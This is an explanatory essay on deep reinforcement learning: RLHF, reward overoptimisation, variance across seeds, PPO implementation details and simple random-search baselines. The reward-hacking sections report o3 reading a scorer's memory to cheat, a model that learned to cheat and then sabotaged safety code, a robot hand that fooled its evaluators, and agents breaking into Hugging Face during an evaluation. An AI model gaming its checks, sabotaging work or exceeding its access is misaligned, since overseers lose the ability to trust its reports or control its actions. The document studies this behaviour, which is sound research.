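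In a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons of short clips performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and after 5,500 comparisons the agent still couldn't clear the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the score because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which unintentionally shaped the reward. Each experiment with human feedback was run only once, which is weak evidence because deep RL is so sensitive to luck.

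OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the team used human feedback to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no existing reward function. A person spent less than an hour making 900 comparisons, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also reported spending two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. Although the team gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves, the result shows that people can teach a behaviour they can recognise but can't easily specify.

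Agents could exploit the learned reward too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. Collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed helped prevent this. OpenAI also described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the evaluators until the researchers added lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

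### From backflips to language models

RLHF works in much the same way for language models, except that people compare two written answers to the same request instead of two video clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations and then applying RLHF. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

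*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that training against a learned reward improved summaries at first. With more training, the predicted reward kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries with lower predicted reward. The same thing happened when the researchers optimised for the ROUGE metric.

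Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they call *overoptimisation*, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models to score highly on the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

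They measured how far training had moved a language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the original give to the same answers. Writing $d$ for the square root of that divergence, they found that the gold score after RL followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each set-up. The score rises while $d$ is small, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls. A simpler method, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, followed $d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers fitted that curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

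Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the fall in the gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving far from the original model, and Irpan credited this penalty with keeping RLHF shallow. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score achievable at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may depend on their settings.

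The gold standard was itself a model, so the exact curves may not hold when people are the judges. The general pattern has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses the amount of preference data and the distance from the original model as separate budgets, and still treats accurate scaling laws as a future goal.

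### Cheating on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can still reward the wrong behaviour. A program checks the answer, so there is no learned reward to fool, but the program checks only what its author thought to test. A model asked to write a sorting function can pass by recognising the test cases and returning stored answers.

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measured such behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because the model could see the code that scored it. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it instead searched the running scorer's memory for the correct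 answer and returned that. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, it answered no, so it probably had not misunderstood the request.

Developers can reduce the problem. In May 2025, Anthropic published a safety report, called a system card, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It reported that the two models wrote code just to satisfy the tests about two-thirds less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Such figures come from the developer's own evaluations, which aren't comparable between laboratories.

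Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied whether a model that learns to cheat on code also behaves worse elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, and trained it by RL on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

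When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere was prevented. Their explanation is that the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with being the kind of system that misbehaves. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the methods of cheating, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

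In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Too weak, or aimed at the wrong thing?

Most of these cases are poor evidence that RL lacks power. The boat outscored people, and the summariser raised its ROUGE score more than the better-written alternative did. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) separates an agent's ability from the choice of reward in small test worlds, some of which have a visible reward for the agent and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. With some tuning, two deep RL agents learned to maximise the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden measure. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm could account for a goal that the reward left out.

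Designers used risky rewards because their agents were too weak to learn from simple ones. Popov and colleagues wrote a complicated reward for this reason. Pretraining has eased this problem for language models, which often get a right answer early enough for developers to reward only right answers, but it hasn't made those answers easier to check.

More capable systems don't necessarily exploit a given reward more. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, each reached its best gold score at almost the same distance from its original model, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was about the same. But they compared only two sizes, on single written answers. A model that can run programs and read the scorer's code has ways to cheat that those models didn't have.

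Theory also gives a reason to expect trouble from agents with many options. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If the agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the choice is limited to a finite set of policies. An imperfect reward may therefore be safe for a machine with a few possible behaviours but unsafe for a general one.

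Reward hacking is a weak objection to reaching AGI through RL, since an agent can be very capable and still pursue the wrong thing. It is a much better argument against assuming that a capable agent will do what its designers meant. Irpan was tired of hearing this argument made with stories about a superhuman AI that turns the world into paperclips, because he thought the ordinary failures in his own field were evidence enough.

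## Repeated runs: random seeds, settings and code

While Irpan and Rahtz reported failures from their own work, other researchers measured how much published deep RL results depended on luck. They kept the algorithm and the task the same, changed one thing that shouldn't matter, and recorded how much the score changed.

An algorithm's score should not depend much on the random seed, which is not part of the method. The scale of the reward shouldn't matter much either, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Two programs that implement the same algorithm should also score about the same. If changing the seed, reward scale or code affects the score as much as switching to a new algorithm does, a new algorithm's advantage over an old one in a paper may be due only to luck or tuning.

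### The same algorithms with different settings

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) studied two algorithms that other papers often used as *baselines*, the established methods a new one has to beat. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the forces on a robot's joints. The paper tested both on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and averaged most results over five runs.

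On HalfCheetah, both algorithms did much better with a larger policy network than with the size some later papers used when running them as baselines. Earlier work recommended multiplying DDPG's rewards by 0.1, but DDPG scored far higher on HalfCheetah without this scaling. A new method can therefore look better than a baseline because its inventors tuned it but not the baseline.

Many of the same researchers went further in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, which added two more algorithms and compared different programs for the same algorithm. These are average scores over five runs, with the same network size throughout:

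| Algorithm and program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 | 1,632 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 2,771 | 593 |
| DDPG, rllab | 1,573 | 749 |

One implementation of TRPO scored 1,939 on HalfCheetah and another scored 205, so anyone trying to beat TRPO could choose the weaker one for comparison. The implementations differed in details that papers often left out, such as how they fitted their value estimates.

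Network size had equally erratic effects. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, scored 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units and only 61 with layers of 400 and 300. The original TRPO code scored about the same with either network. The researchers found that each update changed PPO's policy about 33 times as much in the larger network, so PPO probably needed different settings for that network.

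Reward scale also affected results. DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when the researchers multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. This scaling didn't change the best policy, but the network had to predict much smaller returns, which changes the size of its errors and therefore its updates.

The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the task. DDPG had the highest average of the four on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper and two other simulated robots, so a paper that showed only HalfCheetah would have made DDPG look better than it was overall.

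### Ten runs that looked like two methods

The best-known result in both papers comes from ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah that differed only in their seeds. The researchers divided the runs at random into two groups of five and plotted the average learning curve of each. The curves looked like two different algorithms, and a standard statistical test agreed, with $p = 0.0016$. (A $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work, and researchers usually accept anything below 0.05.)

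Both papers give the same figures, so they report one experiment rather than two independent ones. The same exercise on Hopper produced no significant difference. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the papers plot one of these for each task. The plots show that five runs can mislead, but they are too few to estimate how often that happens.

Some arithmetic helps with that. Suppose an algorithm fails completely in 30% of runs. The chance that five runs all succeed is

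$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

so about one paper in six would show a clean plot with no sign of the problem. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. If a team runs the algorithm ten times and reports the best five, the plot will be clean 95% of the time.

Comparisons also become less reliable. If a success scores 100 points and a failure scores 0, the average scores of two sets of five runs of this algorithm will differ by at least 40 points about 30% of the time.

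The failure rate in this example is realistic. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times to swing up a pendulum, and 30% of the runs failed, the same share as in Irpan's ten pendulum runs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* reviewed seven well-known papers and found that none averaged its results over more than nine runs, and that two reported only their best few. Islam and colleagues found that one of the standard code collections included a program for finding the best random seed.

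### How many seeds?

The first example in *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares "Algo1" with "Algo2" on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each. Both are the same DDPG program, as readers learn after seeing the results. Algo1 still looks better, and the difference is significant in two statistical tests, one of them with $p = 0.031$.

They also estimated how often this happens by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and testing for a difference. With five runs in each group, the bootstrap, a popular test, gave false alarms about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Welch's $t$-test gave fewer, though its rate was still above 5%. So the split of TRPO's ten runs was an unlucky draw, but such draws are common in a field that publishes hundreds of comparisons.

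Too few seeds can also hide a real improvement. Welch's test divides the difference between two average scores by a measure of how much chance could move it:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/N}}$$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the averages, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations between runs, and $N$ is the number of seeds for each algorithm. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explored in different ways. With five seeds each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The second version scored 39% higher, but $t \approx 1.85$ is too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

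If the true difference was that large, five seeds had a 51% chance of missing it and ten seeds had a 19% chance. With ten seeds, the researchers found a significant difference. Most claimed improvements are smaller than 39%, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed. They recommended at least 20 runs just to estimate the spread. Five runs were normal at the time, though one study of random search that year had used 100.

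### One trained agent, many scores

The random seed affects training, but a finished agent's score can also vary widely between plays of the same game. Clary, Foley and colleagues (*Let's Play Again*, 2019) trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds each, and had every finished agent play its game 100 times.

On Breakout, agents trained with PPO averaged 209 points with a standard error of only 3, but the scores of individual games covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. On Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with another algorithm, A2C, fell into two clusters. Their average of 2,425 lay between the clusters and was one of the least likely scores.

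Choosing the agent with the highest single score makes this worse, because it favours erratic agents over good ones. Playing another 100 games takes much less computation than training another agent, but it shows only how reliable one agent is. Measuring how reliably the algorithm produces good agents requires more seeds.

### What made PPO better than TRPO

PPO became one of the most widely used RL algorithms, and OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT. Its inventors had presented one main idea. For each action, PPO computes the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to its old one, and then maximises the average of

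$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

where $A$ is how much better the action turned out than expected, and "clip" means cutting $\rho$ off at the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good action that started with a probability of 50% earns no extra credit once it passes 60%, so the policy has no incentive to change too much at once. TRPO has the same aim but uses a more expensive calculation.

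Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For instance, the program rescales rewards by their recent spread and can lower the learning rate as training goes on. None of these changes is specific to PPO, so the researchers removed them from PPO and added versions of them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each score.

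| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Standard PPO scored 470 points higher than plain TRPO on Hopper. Adding the extra changes to TRPO raised its score by 423 points, so PPO's main idea accounts for only the remaining 47. On Humanoid, TRPO with the changes scored higher than PPO. A version of PPO without clipping, but with carefully chosen extra changes, scored about the same as the standard version on Humanoid and somewhat lower on the other two robots.

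Engstrom and colleagues also found that clipping didn't keep the ratio within its limits. Each round of training starts with a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect, so a large first step can push the ratio well past the limit.

This study counts against researchers' explanations of deep RL's results, but not against the results themselves, because PPO was better than the TRPO program people had been using. Researchers who credit the wrong part of a program will spend their time improving that part, and a newcomer who implements the algorithm from the paper will get a worse program. Rahtz lost months to reward scaling, one of the nine changes.

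### Better statistics, and what they leave out

Running more seeds is the obvious answer, but it takes a lot of computing time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of 50 Atari games would take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. They used a benchmark that needs less computation, Atari 100k, which gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

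The median scores in the original papers were unreliable. The algorithm DER may have been better than OTR, although its published score was lower. CURL's published score was its best during training, while scores for other algorithms were taken at the end. When the researchers scored DER in the same, more generous way, it did far better than CURL's published result. They estimated that comparing medians reliably would take 50 to 100 runs.

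To get more information from a few runs, they proposed that papers report a range for each result instead of a single number, and plot the whole distribution of scores. They recommended replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. It excludes extreme scores but still uses half the data, so it varies less from sample to sample than the median.

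The paper won an award and came with free software. Later papers used its methods, including *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), and Tanaka and Mahmood count a confidence interval around the interquartile mean among the field's most popular measures of uncertainty. Joelle Pineau, a co-author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, also led work on a checklist, introduced by NeurIPS in 2019, on which researchers report how many runs they did and how they chose their settings.

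Better reporting hasn't made the algorithms more stable. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, and it shrinks as they add runs, even if a third of the runs still fail. The interquartile mean can also hide failures, because it leaves out the bottom quarter of scores. If 20% of runs on a task score nothing, all of them fall in that quarter.

Tanaka and Mahmood therefore measured the gap between a nearly worst run (the 5th percentile) and a nearly best one (the 95th), as a share of the possible range of scores. On 21 simulated control tasks, the gap averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, a newer algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The gap never exceeded 5% in their supervised image-recognition experiments. On Atari, the nearly worst runs of DeepMind's Rainbow generally beat DQN's nearly best, but the gap between Rainbow's runs was almost as wide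 as DQN's.

Those image tasks were easy, so the contrast with supervised learning may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers also chose not to run many simulations in parallel, because a real robot can't do that. Tessler had partly credited parallel simulation for deep RL's improved reliability.

How much this instability matters depends on who is using the method. A laboratory with a fast simulator can train ten agents and keep the best, so a 30% failure rate only means more computation. Someone training a single robot in a factory cannot do this. Instability is a weaker objection to deep RL as a route to AGI than it first looks, but it did undermine the evidence that the field's algorithms were getting better.

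### Language models

Much of the luck in these experiments comes from starting with random weights and waiting for the first rewards. A pretrained language model largely avoids both, so its results should depend less on the seed.

Reasoning models' test scores can still be noisy. Hochlehnert and colleagues, in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), tested published models repeatedly and found that changing only the seed could move a score by several percentage points. One popular test, the AIME mathematics contest, has just 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. When the models were tested under uniform conditions, many of the gains that papers had credited to RL were much smaller than claimed. The seeds in these tests control how a trained model samples its answers, so the variation is of the kind that Clary and colleagues found in Atari agents.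 Developers can reduce it by sampling more answers, which takes little computation.

Training itself can also break down, especially when the model has to act over several turns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on four tasks, including a slot-machine choice, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated shopping website. They used PPO and a related method, GRPO, which has the model make several attempts at the same task and scores each against the group's average:

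$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ of $G$. An attempt counts as good only if it beats the others, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward.

On the slot machines and Sokoban, scores rose and then collapsed. The models' reasoning, which had been varied, shrank to a few stock phrases. In one slot-machine run, the warning signs began around step 70, when the spread of rewards reached its lowest point. The average reward peaked around step 120, and the updates became very large around step 170, after which recovery was unlikely.

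The researchers delayed the collapse by training only on starting positions where the model's results varied most. On a fourth task, crossing a frozen lake, PPO normally remained stable for about 100 steps. Keeping the 75% of positions with the most varied results extended this to 140 steps, and keeping only the top 50% prevented the collapse.

Both methods succeeded on the shopping site, where the model scored well from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that its knowledge of language helped, which fits the idea that pretraining makes RL more stable. But the shopping model had 3 billion parameters and the others only 0.5 billion, so size may have helped too. All of these models were tiny compared with commercial systems. Research on the problem continues in the follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (2026), which is about "reasoning collapse".

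There is more encouraging evidence from longer runs on problems with checkable answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, including the Rishabh Agarwal who led the Atari study, fitted an S-shaped curve to each training run:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of computing $C$, $R_0$ is the share it solved at the start, and $A$ is now the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computing needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With a stable training recipe, a curve fitted to the earlier part of a run predicted the later part well. Some design choices changed the ceiling, while many others changed only how quickly the model approached it.

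Nobody could have drawn such a curve for HalfCheetah in 2017, because two sets of five runs of the same algorithm could differ enough to look like different algorithms. Developers can't afford repeated runs at the largest scale, but these curves partly replace them by letting developers compare training recipes on short runs and extrapolate. The curves come mainly from mathematics problems that the model answers in one turn, though, not from multi-turn tasks like those on which RAGEN's models collapsed.

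## Simple search methods as baselines

To find out whether a task needs deep RL, a researcher has to try a much simpler method on it, because repeating runs with new seeds can show only whether one deep RL algorithm beats another. If the simpler method does about as well, either the deep RL algorithm's added complexity helps little or the task is too easy to show how it helps. In 2017 and 2018 several groups made this comparison on Atari games and simulated robots, and the simpler methods did much better than most people expected.

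### Changing the weights instead of the actions

A policy-gradient agent explores by choosing each action partly by chance, so the algorithm must determine which of perhaps thousands of choices affected the score. A simple search method instead changes the network's weights at random once, plays a whole game with the changed network, and uses only the final score.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, did this at OpenAI. In each round, their program makes $n$ copies of the policy's weights $\theta$, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to each copy, and plays an episode with each. It then moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

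$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the total reward of copy $i$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method needs no value estimates or discount factor. It also runs well on many computers at once, because they can generate the same noise from shared random seeds and so only need to send each other their scores.

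On 51 Atari games, evolution strategies scored higher than the published results for A3C on 23 and lower on 28. The two methods used about the same amount of computation, but evolution strategies needed a billion frames per game and A3C needed 320 million. A billion frames is more than six months of continuous play, which 720 processors completed in about an hour. Their relative scores varied greatly between games. Evolution strategies scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, but 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552.

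On simulated robots, evolution strategies needed about 60% as much data as TRPO to reach TRPO's final score on HalfCheetah, but seven times as much on Hopper and eight times as much on the two-legged Walker2d. Using 1,440 processor cores, evolution strategies trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes.

The method was slightly more complicated than its formula. When Salimans and colleagues added noise to DeepMind's Atari network, the resulting agent often took the same action whatever was on the screen. They had to add a step that rescales the signals inside the network before the noise produced varied behaviour.

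### Evolution without averaging

Later that year, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tried an even cruder method at Uber in *Deep Neuroevolution*. Their genetic algorithm scores a population of 1,000 networks and keeps the best few as parents. It fills the next generation with copies of randomly chosen parents, adding noise to each copy, and also keeps the best network unchanged. Unlike evolution strategies, it doesn't estimate which way to move by averaging over all the noise.

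A genetic algorithm was used to train networks with over four million weights, a size at which many researchers had assumed such a simple method would fail. On 13 Atari games, A3C had the best score on four, and DQN, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm each had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days, although the genetic algorithm used a billion frames and DQN used 200 million.

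Such and colleagues also tested plain random search, which tries one random network after another and keeps the best. It always did worse than the genetic algorithm, but it beat DQN on three of the 13 games and A3C on six. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before selection had produced any new networks, so DQN can hardly have learned much on either.

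These comparisons are rough. The researchers chose five of the 13 games because evolution strategies did well on them and four because evolution strategies did badly. They compared their method with the original DQN, not with improved versions such as Rainbow, and ran it only five times per game. They didn't claim that the genetic algorithm was better overall. They attributed random search's successes to something, perhaps local optima or noisy updates, that was holding the deep RL algorithms back on particular games.

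### Policies without a neural network

For simulated robots, researchers could also simplify the policy. In a *linear policy*, the force on each joint is a weighted sum of the observations. The weights form a table $M$, and the action for observations $x$ is $Mx$.

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies with a policy-gradient method and got results competitive with those of neural networks on the standard tasks. They also found that the usual training taught a robot little more than to follow one path from its normal starting position. Policies trained from varied starting positions could recover from large pushes. The standard tasks therefore did not require a deep network or test whether a robot could cope with much outside its routine.

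### One update by hand

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, combined linear policies with a stripped-down version of evolution strategies. They called the result Augmented Random Search (ARS). The fullest version rescales the observations so that each has a similar influence, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw $N$ random directions. Each direction $\delta_k$ contains one random number for every weight in $M$.
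2. For each direction, play one episode with the weights $M + \nu\delta_k$ and another with $M - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number. Call the rewards $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
3. Rank the directions by the higher of their two rewards, and keep the best $b$.
4. Calculate $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of the $2b$ rewards from the directions that remain.
5. Update the weights:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R} \sum_{k=1}^{b} \left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

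Suppose a policy balances a pole by pushing with force $m_1 \times \text{angle} + m_2 \times \text{speed}$, and its current weights $(m_1, m_2)$ are $(1.00,\ 0.50)$. The search uses $\nu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, tries three directions and keeps two.

| Direction | Weights with the change added | Reward | Weights with the change subtracted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1.10, 0.40) | 11 | (0.90, 0.60) | 9 |
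| (0.5, 1) | (1.05, 0.60) | 3 | (0.95, 0.40) | 17 |
| (−1, 0.5) | (0.90, 0.55) | 6 | (1.10, 0.45) | 7 |

The last direction goes, because its better reward is only 7. The other four rewards average 10 and have a standard deviation of 5. The differences in reward are $11 - 9 = 2$ and $3 - 17 = -14$, so the new weights are

$$(1.00,\ 0.50) + \frac{0.1}{2 \times 5}\Big[2\,(1, -1) - 14\,(0.5, 1)\Big] = (0.95,\ 0.34)$$

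The update moves the weights towards the pair that earned 17, and only slightly in the direction that made a small difference. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more as training goes on. A humanoid that runs well may fall over immediately after a small change to its weights, so the differences in reward become huge. Mania and colleagues found that without the division, the steps after 300 updates would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

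### How well it worked

ARS was competitive on the standard simulated robots. These are the average numbers of episodes that each method needed to reach a set reward, over three seeds:

| Task | ARS, linear policy | Policy gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
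| Ant | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |

The best linear policy earned an average reward of 11,600 on the humanoid, which researchers considered one of the hardest tasks that RL could solve. Mania and colleagues knew of no higher published result. However, this was the best of many combinations of settings and seeds, and the humanoid's reward includes 5 points for every step on which it stays upright, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Because this bonus kept trapping ARS in policies that just stood there, Mania and colleagues used their understanding of the task to change the reward, removing the bonus during training and restoring it for the final scores.

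ARS also needed little computation. A typical run reached a reward of 6,000 on the humanoid in 21 minutes on 48 processors. That is about 16 hours of processor time, compared with 240 hours for evolution strategies, and it is the basis for the paper's claim of a 15-fold saving. The saving was roughly 12 to 20 times on other machines in the same comparison.

Newer deep RL methods still beat ARS in some comparisons. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic (SAC) scored about 11,500 and ARS 5,024. After a million steps on Walker2d, PPO scored about 3,500 and ARS 894. Whether these methods did better than ARS with the same experience depended on the task and the amount of training.

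Because ARS needed so little computation, the researchers could run it with 100 seeds on each task. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. On the humanoid task, a quarter of the runs reached a score of 6,000 within 13 minutes, while another quarter needed more than 45 minutes. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. ARS uses neither a neural network nor value estimates, so those can't be the only causes of the variation between seeds in deep RL, and some of it must come from the tasks.

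### Recht's wider criticism

Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley researcher in optimisation and control who co-invented ARS, made a broader case in his 2018 blog series, *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that policy gradient is itself a kind of random search, since it tries random variations and reinforces the ones that score well. He also proposed a "linearization principle": a method that behaves badly on simple linear problems will probably behave badly on complicated ones too, so researchers should test methods on the simple ones first.

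The ARS paper proposes a problem for such checks, the *linear quadratic regulator*. A system's state $x_t$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control and $w_t$ is random noise, and the aim is to keep both the state and the control small. If $A$ and $B$ are known, engineers can calculate the best possible controller, so they can see exactly how far a learned one falls short. Nobody can do this for HalfCheetah, where the highest possible reward is unknown.

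Mania and colleagues tested ARS on one such problem. It found nearly optimal controllers, but a method that estimated $A$ and $B$ from data and then calculated a controller needed orders of magnitude fewer samples. They recommended more work on methods that learn a model, and they didn't present random search as the way forward.

They also objected to the way researchers measured sample efficiency. Papers reported how many episodes an algorithm needed with its best settings, but not how many were used to find those settings. In principle, someone could tune a method on one task until it appeared to solve the task almost at once, although it would be no faster on a new one. Discarding the weaker directions had made ARS itself look more efficient in this way, because it added another setting to tune. They wanted researchers to treat each simulated robot as one instance of a problem, tuning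 on some instances and testing on others. Bellemare and colleagues had proposed much the same for Atari in 2012.

This criticism applies more to the evidence for particular algorithms than to the idea of learning from reward. Evolution strategies and ARS also learn by trial and error from a reward, so their success doesn't suggest that learning from reward works poorly. The results did weaken the claim that progress on simulated robots was progress towards general intelligence, because much of the same progress was possible with a controller that was just a table of weights.

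### When searching the weights works better

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2020), in *Exploration in Action Space*, explained why ARS did so well on these robots and when it should do badly. Their argument compares how many random numbers each method has to make sense of. Searching the weights means searching a space with one dimension per weight. Varying the actions means making a separate random change to every action at every step. If the policy has $d$ weights, an episode lasts $H$ steps and each action consists of $p$ numbers, searching the weights should need fewer samples when

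$$d < H \times p$$

In Walker2d, each action consists of 6 numbers and an episode lasts about 1,000 steps, so a method that varies the actions searches about 6,000 dimensions. Vemula and colleagues give the corresponding figure for ARS as 17, which is the number of values the robot observes. The linear policy that ARS searches over has 17 inputs and 6 outputs, so it actually has $17 \times 6 = 102$ weights, still about 60 times fewer than 6,000.

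They then tested problems on which ARS should lose. In one, a network with 21,840 weights made a single decision, identifying a handwritten digit, and received $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, learned much faster than ARS. They also proved that for a simple prediction task with $d$ inputs, the number of samples their weight-searching method needs grows with $d^2$, while the number needed to search over predictions doesn't depend on $d$.

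The third test was a linear control problem with 100 state variables and one control, where the rule predicts that ARS should overtake REINFORCE at 100 steps. REINFORCE consistently did better up to 40 steps, but ARS overtook it only at 160, by which point REINFORCE's results varied wildly between seeds. The rule correctly predicted that the advantage would switch to ARS, but only roughly predicted where.

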